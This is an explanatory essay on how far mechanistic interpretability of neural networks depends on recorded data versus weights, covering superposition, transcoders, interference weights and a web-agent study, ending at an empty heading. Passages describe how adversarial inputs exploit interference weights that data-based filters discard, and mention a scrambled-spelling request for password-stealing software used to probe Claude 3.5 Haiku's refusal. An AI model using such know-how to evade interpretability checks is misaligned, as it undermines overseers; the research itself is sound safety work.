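# How much interpretability should rely on data, and when real traces of a model help or mislead

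## What does it mean for an explanation of a network to depend on data?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, up to trillions in the largest models. A training process adjusts these numbers little by little until the network does well on a great many examples. Developers don't choose the numbers by hand, so nobody designed the procedure the trained network uses, and usually nobody knows what it is.

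Researchers can gather evidence about that procedure by running the network on some inputs and recording what happens inside it, or by studying the trained numbers themselves. The choice matters for safety because a developer might want to claim that a model usually behaves well, that it hardly ever fails, or that no input can make it do some particular thing. Evidence that is sufficient for one of these claims can be worthless for another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a demanding standard because nobody can run the network on all of them.

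### Weights, activations, features, circuits

A network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron of this kind with weights 2 and −1 outputs 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4. When they are 1 and 5, the sum is −3, so it outputs 0. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The values that pass through the neuron, called activations, depend on the input. A trace is the record of a network's activations and output when it runs on one input. For a language model, the input is text split into words and word fragments called tokens, and the output is a score for each token that might come next.

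A single activation is a number, so researchers look for features, which are properties that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Sometimes a feature corresponds to one neuron. Often it is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the feature is more strongly present the further the activations extend along that direction. Olah acknowledges in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a satisfying definition of a feature is hard to find. If a feature must be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes properties that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, but admits that this is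 fuzzy.

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions by overlapping their directions. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature then also registers along the other two directions at −0.5 of its strength, which does little harm if the features are rarely active together. Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but how much it explains is disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now classifies about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons as having one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from guaranteeing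 a complete picture of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also assesses plain neurons more favorably than the field used to.

A circuit, finally, is a subset of a network's parts that researchers say carries out one behaviour.

### Watching a program run, or reading its code

Olah compares a network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the architecture to the processor that executes it, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. Software engineers have used both static and dynamic analysis to study programs for decades. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and reasons about everything the program could do. Dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does.

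*Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst) explains that a static analysis is normally sound, meaning that its conclusions hold for every input. But it cannot keep track of every possible state of the program, so it works with a simplified description and loses detail. For a function that returns the absolute value of its argument, a cautious analysis may report only that the result is never negative, or merely that it is a number. Both statements are true, but the second is nearly useless. Lecture slides with the same title, Ernst (2018), give a smaller example. Suppose the analysis has established that x is 3, 5 or 7, and the program then copies x into y and adds one to x. The analysis can conclude that y is 3, 5 or 7 and x is 4, 6 or 8. If it had recorded only that x was prime, it could still conclude that y is prime, but almost nothing about the new value of x.

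Some questions are impossible, or nearly impossible, to answer with static analysis. For example, even exponential-time algorithms cannot always determine precisely whether two pointers in a program refer to the same place in memory. Dynamic analysis can check this in a single machine cycle while the program runs. Its results are exact for every run it observes, but they are not guaranteed to hold for the next one. Ernst warns that with badly chosen test inputs, the results describe the inputs rather than the program, and that an engineer may have trouble telling the difference.

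The Daikon invariant detector illustrates this warning. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins et al., 2007) defines an invariant as a property that holds at a certain point in a program, for instance that x is never zero. The detector starts from a long list of candidate properties and discards each one that some run violates. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell et al., 1999) introduced the method and tried it on a textbook program that adds up the elements of an array. The researchers ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 numbers, each between −100 and 100. The detector found the property that matters, that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also reported that the array always has between 7 and 13 elements and that no element is below −100. Those two properties held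 in every trace, but they came from the choice of test arrays, and the program itself works on arrays of any length. When the researchers instead drew the lengths and values from exponential distributions, which spread them much more widely, the output matched the textbook's specification almost exactly.

The same experiment contains a less obvious mistake. The detector also reports that two values are never equal if they would probably have matched by chance in the samples seen so far. It took a sample at the start of each pass through the program's loop, 1,107 in all, and reported that the first element of the array never equals the last. But the array does not change while the loop runs, so the samples repeated the same 100 arrays, and Ernst and colleagues note that the repetitions wrongly added support. The same problem applies to networks, where a million activations recorded from a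 thousand documents amount to far fewer than a million independent observations.

Ernst thinks people exaggerate the difference between static and dynamic analysis. Each can directly examine only some of a program's possible executions. A dynamic analysis examines the ones the test suite produces, while a static analysis might examine the ones that run each loop at most once. Dynamic analysis would be sound if it ran the program on every possible input, and static analysis would be exact if it tracked every possible state, but neither is feasible for any program of interest.

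A language model has too many possible inputs to examine one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Olah is still optimistic about understanding networks, because programmers understand programs with similarly large input spaces. They can do this because code is a finite description of what a program does on every input, and a network's weights are the same kind of description. Olah once favoured explaining only what a network does on realistic inputs, but now argues that these are also too varied to enumerate, since any object might enter any photograph from any side.

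### A program without variable names

The analogy between networks and programs is limited because a network's variables are harder to identify. A reader learns little from "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for. Source code usually helps by naming its variables, but a network's weights come without names. Compiled binaries have also lost most of their variable names, which is why Olah prefers that comparison, but someone who takes a binary apart can often see where one variable in memory ends and the next begins. In a network, even that is unclear. A weight describes how strongly one activation affects another, and Olah holds that nobody can understand the weight before understanding the activations at both ends. The easiest way to find out what an activation stands for is to run the network and see which inputs make it large, so even an explanation of the weights tends to depend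 on data.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, all the weights of some small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, and no way to run them. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures in ten classes, whose standard numbering puts the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, but it named the classes by the standard order and got all nine pairs it interpreted wrong. For example, it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse. On another classifier, which sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described animal photographs and named the output for trees "frog". The weights contained the structure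 of the classes but not their names. Ahmed ran most of these conditions only once, and a reader with a calculator, or with permission to run the network, might well do better.

A trace can quickly supply a label for a feature when its weights do not. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), one language model feature had its strongest weight connections to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which do not explain the feature. A trace on the prompt "The team completed all" showed that the largest contribution came from the word "all".

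### Finding, stating and testing

Data can play a part in how researchers found an explanation, what it describes, and how they tested it, so it helps to consider each separately. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering in roughly the same way, into decomposing a network, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions.

A finding depends on data whenever the method behind it learns from recorded activations. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Another method runs CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on a large image collection such as ImageNet and labels each part of the model by what it responds to. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) object that such labels inherit any biases in the image collection. Their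 method uses no images and instead applies standard linear algebra to split the weight matrices of CLIP's image encoder into simpler directions.

The content of an explanation can also depend on data. Gentile and colleagues name each direction they find with phrases from a fixed list, which they pass through CLIP's text encoder. They note that picking the nearest phrases can mislead. If the list has only "apple" and "red", a direction that stands for a red apple may be named as just one of them, so they describe each direction by a weighted combination of phrases. They call the method data-free, which is fair for how it splits the weights, but the naming step still runs part of the model on a list that somebody chose.

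An explanation can also depend on data explicitly, by specifying which inputs it covers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as a simpler program whose steps line up with the network's layers. Its accuracy is judged to within ε on an input distribution D, which specifies which inputs occur and how often. Each step must match what the corresponding layer computes on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs drawn from D, and replacing the layer with that step must leave the output unchanged at least as often. They also require this of runs of steps taken together, because small errors in single steps can add up. The same explanation may therefore pass for one choice of D and fail for another.

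To test an explanation of a small network that judges whether logical formulas are satisfiable, Palumbo and colleagues generated random formulas of ten clauses with up to five variables and counted violations of the explanation. They set aside 200,000 formulas for the analysis and used 40% of them as test data. If an explanation had made no mistakes on those 80,000 formulas, we could say with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 0.004% on formulas generated in the same way. That bound would not apply to deliberately awkward formulas. Tests that alter a network's activations while it runs have a further problem, because they often push the activations off-distribution, into states that ordinary inputs almost never produce, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows.

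How a researcher finds an explanation doesn't determine how they have to support it. For example, a researcher might get an idea from ten prompts and then prove, by algebra on the weights, that it holds for every input. Another might derive an explanation from the weights but have only a sample of web pages as evidence for it.

### Which data?

Language-model researchers most often use pretraining text, the web pages, books and code on which the model originally trained. This text is broad but looks little like a conversation with a chatbot. To isolate one behaviour, researchers write a prompt template, a sentence with slots for names or numbers, and fill it in a few hundred ways so that only the slots vary. Developers can also use the conversations people have with deployed models. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3-8B on a public collection of such chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Understanding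 and steering Llama 3* reports that, of the datasets Goodfire tried, this one gave the most effective features for chat applications. Model-written text is easy to produce and can fill gaps, such as examples of deception that real users seldom supply, but it reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it.

Other inputs look nothing like real ones. Uniform sampling makes every possible input equally likely. Gaussian inputs are vectors of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used Gaussian vectors and matrices to teach a language model the arithmetic it needs to read another network's weights. Such inputs are easy to reason about mathematically, but a uniformly random string of tokens is gibberish, and people rarely want to know how a model behaves on average on gibberish.

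### Right on average, or right everywhere

Write f for the network and g for the explanation, treated as a function that predicts the network's output. An explanation is faithful when g matches f, and there are two standard ways to measure the mismatch:

- average error: E[ |f(x) − g(x)| ], with x drawn from D
- worst-case error: max |f(x) − g(x)|, over every possible x

An explanation g can have a tiny average error and a large worst-case error. Suppose g is right except on one input in a million, where it is off by 1. Its average error is 0.000001 and its worst-case error is 1. An explanation that is off by 0.000001 on every input has the same average error, but its worst-case error is only 0.000001, which no one would worry about.

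These cases are hard to tell apart by sampling. A test on 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the bad one, and a tester needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that answers a billion requests a day would receive it about a thousand times a day. These figures assume that inputs are drawn from D, but a person who has discovered the bad input can send it every time. If D never produces that input, the average error is zero however large the sample.

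A small average error is good evidence about usual behaviour, provided that D resembles the usual inputs. It helps with rare failures only if the sample is large enough that it would probably include them, or if we have a further argument about how the network works. A claim about every possible input needs a bound on the worst case. Palumbo and colleagues would ideally have the explanation agree with the network on every input, but they call this requirement "much too strong in practice". An explanation simple enough for a person to follow leaves something out, and among 10^47 prompts there is probably one where the omission matters. We can instead bound the worst case over a limited set, such as all inputs of a certain length, which tells us more than an average error but less than a bound over all inputs.

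### Two inputs that always agree

An explanation can have zero average error on the available data and still be wrong about how the network works. Suppose a network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It copies x1 to an intermediate value, copies that value to the output, and ignores x2. In all the available data, x1 and x2 happen to be equal, and someone who studies the traces concludes that the network outputs x2.

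The explanation fits every trace, and it also passes a test that many researchers regard as stronger than observation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for the field. Under this theory, researchers test an explanation by intervening: they change a value inside the network, make the matching change in the explanation, and check whether the results agree. For example, if we force the intermediate value to 1 while both inputs are 0, the network outputs 1, as the explanation predicts. Only inputs on which x1 and x2 differ reveal the error. On (1, 0) the network outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0, and on (0, 1) the network outputs 0 and the explanation predicts 1. The weights also reveal the error immediately, because the weight on x1 is 1 and the weight on x2 is 0.

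This seems to be a problem, because we look for a mechanism to predict what happens on inputs that are not in the data, and here the wrong mechanism gives the wrong prediction. Some would say it is not a problem, since "outputs x1" and "outputs x2" are the same function on the data in question, and nothing observable separates them.

Another answer is that this puzzle arises for any finite set of traces. Given any finite list of inputs, one can build a second network that agrees with the first on the list and differs elsewhere, by having it check whether the input is on the list and add one to the answer if not. Traces alone therefore never single out a mechanism, and researchers always need some assumption about what networks are like. This is correct, but the assumptions can largely determine whether an explanation appears to fit. To compare an explanation with a network, researchers need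 a map from the network's activations to the explanation's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable conditions a perfect match always exists, and reports matches above 80% on networks with random, untrained weights. Allowing only linear maps removes this difficulty but assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false.

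A more practical reply is to attach the condition to the explanation, as in "outputs x2, whenever x1 = x2". Ernst and colleagues' invariant detector does something similar. When two variables are equal in every trace, it reports the equality and drops one of them from further analysis, so a programmer can see that the traces didn't distinguish them. The condition limits the explanation's predictions to inputs where they hold, but the account of the mechanism is still wrong, since the network reads x1 even on the input (1, 1). Someone also has to notice the regularity, which is easy in a toy network with two inputs. Internet text has more regularities than anyone could list, and the inputs may lie on an intricate curve that the network doesn't use, a case that *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes.

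Suppose we train a network that computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 on data where the two inputs are always equal, and it has to learn to output their shared value. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at 0.3 and 0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. The network is then correct on all the data, but it outputs 0.6 on (1, 0), so "outputs x1" and "outputs x2" are both false. Its output on (1, 0) depends on its random initial weights.

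A real instance comes from Ahmed's experiments, where one dataset consisted of greyscale images of Japanese characters. Each image was copied into the red, green and blue channels of a network built for colour, so the three inputs were always identical. Under the software's default settings, two first-layer weights can start at most 0.385 apart, and with identical channels they can never drift further apart. Claude, which had only the weights, noticed that no pair of channels exceeded this limit (the largest gaps in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345) and concluded that the training images were not in colour. It was right, but its reasoning was weaker than it looked, because two networks that Ahmed had trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382.

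## What do real traces show that the weights alone do not?

Someone who could read every weight in a network correctly still wouldn't know what its inputs and outputs stand for, or which of its connections ever do anything, and a safety claim needs both pieces of information.

### What the classes are

A farm robot might photograph plants, classify them as broad-leaved plants or grasses, and spray the broad-leaved ones with weedkiller. In a wheat field, it kills weeds and spares the crop, because wheat is a grass. The same robot, with the same weights, would kill a soybean crop, because soybeans have broad leaves. Even someone who understood the weights perfectly could not tell whether the robot is safe without knowing which field it will work in.

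Training leaves an imprint of the data in the weights, so a good enough reader could recover some of the meaning from them. But training only has to preserve what helps with the task. If leaf shape is enough to separate the two classes, the classifier may keep nothing about which plants people eat, which is what the farmer cares about. Similarly, in Ahmed's experiments, Claude could group the vehicle classes from the weights but could not name them.

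Language models are an easier case because people can read the tokens they take in and produce. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate how strongly each token in the vocabulary activates one feature. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. But the argument about the robot still applies, because a feature for Polish surnames is harmless in a model that sorts a library catalogue and alarming in one that ranks job applicants.

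It is even harder to learn from the weights what a network lacks. The robot's classifier has no class for a child among the plants, and nothing in its weights indicates that children sometimes walk into fields. Traces help only if someone has recorded a child in a field.

Traces can also suggest the wrong meaning for a feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) labelled features of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking at the texts that activated them most. They took one feature to stand for sums that end in 5, but it responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. They could correct the label because they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can test every relevant input for features related to refusing harmful requests, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the labels there to be worse.

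### Splitting a connection in two

To see which connections a network uses, researchers must first measure how strongly one feature affects another. Most language models are transformers, in which each token has its own list of activations, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, process each token separately. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back.

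A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input, so the strength of the connection changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that if one trace shows a feature for Polish surnames activating some later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

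They addressed this with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder copies activations, whereas a transcoder T reads the input x of an MLP and learns to predict its output, using only a few active features at a time. Training makes this quantity small:

- ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector d, which the transcoder multiplies by that activation and adds to the output. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t on the same token, the direct contribution of s to t is

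- a_s(x) × (d_s · e_t)

Here a_s(x) is the activation of s on this input, and the dot product d_s · e_t multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The activation comes from a trace. The dot product is the same for every input, so it describes the connection in general.

Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

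The second factor does not depend on the input, but it does depend on data, because the transcoder was trained on recorded activations. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the model and go badly wrong on other inputs.

Their own version is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the smaller model's MLPs with the transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of varied test prompts. They mostly used these features to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affected each other on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing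 tools* (2025) then made the method available for models with public weights.

### Connections that the data never uses

An attribution graph explains one prompt. For a general picture, Ameisen and colleagues calculate a "virtual weight" between every two features. They take the decoder vectors that the source feature s writes at each layer before the target t, add them together, and take the dot product with the encoder vector of t:

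- V(s, t) = (Σ d_s,ℓ) · e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from that of s to the last one before t

This is possible because every layer adds to the same stream. The number leaves out influence that travels through attention or through other features.

Superposition makes many of these numbers misleading. In the earlier example, three features share two dimensions. A network could read each one out with a neuron that replaces negative values with zero. Ideally each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own neuron and 0 to the other two, but the overlap makes those two weights −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the neurons correctly output 1, 0 and 0. If all three are active at that strength, every sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the network loses all three. But if the features never occur together, the unwanted weights cause no errors,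 so training does not push them toward zero.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted connections interference weights. They consider defining interference as the difference between a weight and the value it would have in a larger network without superposition, or as any weight that can be removed without making the network's predictions worse. They trained two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

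Useful and interfering weights seem to overlap in size in real language models, so researchers probably can't remove interference by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues built a more realistic toy network that has this overlap. Removing weights one at a time would show which ones are useful, but ten million features have 10^14 pairs, too many to test this way.

A cheaper approach is to count how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic from real text:

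- expected residual attribution: E[a_s × 1(a_t > 0)] × V(s, t)

The term 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so this is the average contribution of s to t over all tokens, with the contribution counted as zero wherever t is inactive. Suppose an active feature always has strength 1. A connection with a weight of 0.8 whose features occur together once in a million tokens scores 0.8 × 0.000001 = 0.0000008. Another with a weight of 0.1 whose features occur together once in ten tokens scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second connection scores 12,500 times higher even though its weight is one eighth as large.

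They prefer a variant that gives more influence to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

- target-weighted version: E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t] × V(s, t)

The division makes a large difference for rare features. When every active feature has strength 1, the fraction is the share of the target's appearances in which the source is also active. Suppose the target of the 0.8 connection is active only once in a million tokens, always with the source. The fraction is then 1 and the connection keeps its full score of 0.8. If the target is instead active once in a thousand tokens, but still only once in a million with the source, the fraction is 0.001 and the score falls to 0.0008. The choice of ranking formula therefore matters a good deal to a researcher looking for rare behaviour.

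For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. After reweighting, many more of the top connections made sense, and one to an ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it. If the tokens were independent samples, we could be 95% confident that such a pair is active together on fewer than about one in 50 million tokens, which could still be up to 20 times a day in a service that processes a billion tokens daily.

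Reweighting also gives some tiny virtual weights high scores merely because their features often occur together. More seriously, it misses connections through which one feature switches another off. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for familiar names suppress these "can't answer" features. If the suppression works every time, the two are never active together and the connection scores zero, even though anyone investigating why a model makes up answers would want to know about it.

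### Does counting help?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gave the first clear example of interference in a trained language model. The model has a single layer and 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the model usually outweigh it. Turner and colleagues could not tell any of this from the size of the weight and had to check the text.

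Large weights can also suggest the wrong cause. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in computer code, but the largest positive direct weights into it come from token positions. In traces from 271 passages, position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancelled, leaving a roughly constant amount. Someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that the feature depends on a token's position.

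Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by estimating how much each one changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only about 0.01 from about 3.33 at the end of training. But about half of a random sample of weights still helped the model on average, and tens of millions of connections remain after filtering, even in a model with one layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units than tokens and transcoder features would help more than a better filter.

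Combining weights with counts of how often features are active together identifies important features better than using either alone, at least in vision models. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on three image models. They ranked the features behind each of 50 ImageNet classes three times, once by virtual weight, once by how often features were active together, and once by the product of the two. Then they replaced the top ten features in each ranking with their average values and measured how accurately the model classified images. A larger drop in accuracy means the features at the top of that ranking matter more.

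| Model | Nothing removed | Ten random features | Top ten by weight | Top ten by co-activation | Top ten by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The result for CLIP is striking. The result for DINO, a model that learned from images without labels, is much less striking, because the product beat the weights by only 0.05, less than the 0.06 change in CLIP's accuracy from removing random features. The test also somewhat favours counting, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a ranking loses little by dropping features that are rarely active on such photographs.

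### When a discarded connection matters

Filtering by co-activation assumes that features which have not activated together in the data won't do so later. But an attacker can look for an input that activates them together. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong.

Interference offers a simple explanation of how adversarial attacks work. Suppose a hundred other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Each one adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the target, which the network can easily suppress on its own. Together they add 0.5, which may be enough to activate the target. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so they rarely produce such a large sum.

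In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed more features into each dimension, but the researchers hesitated to say how much this explains attacks on real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active, which controls how much superposition develops. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the features had formed opposite pairs. They also trained networks on adversarial examples to make them more robust, and those networks ended up with less superposition.

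Gorton and Lewis's evidence for real networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in one. They compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 with different degrees of robustness, and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust ones more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, while images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker single-step attack raised the number by only 2%. The experiments make superposition a plausible cause of adversarial examples in real networks, but they can't show how much it contributes.

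Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the explanation by predicting the attacks. In small linear networks, they used the weights to derive the alteration that best pushes an input from one class to another, then ran a standard attack algorithm to search for alterations independently. The predicted and discovered alterations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored about 0. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes apart, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, the match improved with more superposition. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.16 when the layer before the output had ten dimensions and 0.89 when it had two. The same pattern appeared in classifiers without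 such a narrow layer, where a stronger training penalty on large weights, which makes a network use fewer dimensions, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but that other things can cause them too.

They also note that natural data doesn't activate features in the combinations these attacks use. A filter based on natural data would therefore give low scores to some of the connections an attacker needs, whereas reading all the weights predicts the attack.

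Whether interference weights matter depends on the safety claim. Olah and colleagues think that alignment work can probably ignore them, or at least that they matter much less than the useful weights, but say they are "not fully convinced". Their view is reasonable for claims about what a model usually does, because training selected for the useful weights and left the interference weights as a side effect. But it can't support a claim about every possible input, and relying on it is risky even for a claim about rare failures if people are searching for those failures.

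Replacement networks also have trouble with unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal because, on the scrambled words, nearly everything in the attribution graph was error, meaning activity that the transcoder could not reproduce.

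### A web agent on live websites

Researchers have worked out most known circuits using short, tidy prompts. To study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, for example, they can compare "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The key to the cabinet is". *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual tools to a messier case, in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites, with at most ten steps per task. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. The researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list instead of clicking an available link labelled "Shop".

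The 300 runs contained 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated. Aghzal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones. A probe that read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it scored a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Before it began its answer, the model had apparently often settled on a plan that did not fit the page.

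They also changed the model's activations along a probe's direction while it ran. This corrected 85% of hallucinations and turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. In 1,000 actions with the same mix as the dataset, it would correct about 277 hallucinations and cause about 47, a net reduction of about 230.

The attempt to find a circuit went much worse. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened or weakened many combinations of attention and MLP layers, but the best combination fixed only 8.9% of hallucinations. They could cause hallucinations by multiplying one MLP's output by ten, but the model then produced broken strings of letters and digits. Its natural mistakes looked like "Search make, model, or keyword", a sensible label for a box that wasn't there. A researcher who had only the artificial failures might have explained those instead of the mistakes the model makes naturally.

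Real runs also showed where the model gets its information. When the researchers scrambled the list of actions, the model often chose the same valid action anyway. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element earlier in the run and could copy it from its record of past actions. A single-step prompt has no such record, so researchers who studied only single steps could easily have concluded that the model always reads from the list. But real runs made controlled comparisons harder. To create matched pairs, Aghzal and colleagues removed the action the model had chosen, but this led to a hallucination only 38% of the time, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable.

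A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not transfer well to these traces. The features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words, so they did not clearly explain the hallucinations. The probes were trained on the agent's own runs, but they depended on how the actions were formatted. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The researchers designed the list of actions, so even traces from live websites partly reflect their choices.

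## When do traces describe the data rather than the model?

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Aghzal and colleagues tried on their web agent, can learn only from the activations in its training set. Some of what it learns may reflect the text more than the model.

### How a sparse autoencoder gets its features

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a typical recipe. Goodfire ran conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, recorded the residual stream at layer 19 on every token, and shuffled the records so that neighbouring tokens did not arrive together. The autoencoder converts each recorded activation x into a list of feature strengths h, and converts h back into an approximation x̂:

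- h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The list h is usually many times longer than x. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this loss small on average:

- ‖x − x̂‖² + β × (sum of the strengths in h)

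It has the same form as the transcoder's loss, with β weighting the penalty for using many features at once. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features on each token, for example 32.

This loss does not depend on what the model later does with x. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more direction. One candidate appears with strength 1 on a tenth of all tokens, so leaving it out adds 1² × 0.1 = 0.1 to the average error. Another appears with strength 10, but only on one token in 100,000, so leaving it out adds 10² × 0.00001 = 0.001. Training favours the first, even if the model never uses it and relies on the second to refuse dangerous requests. In a dataset where the second direction appears on one token in a hundred, leaving it out would add 1 to the error, so training would favour it instead.

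### The same model on different text

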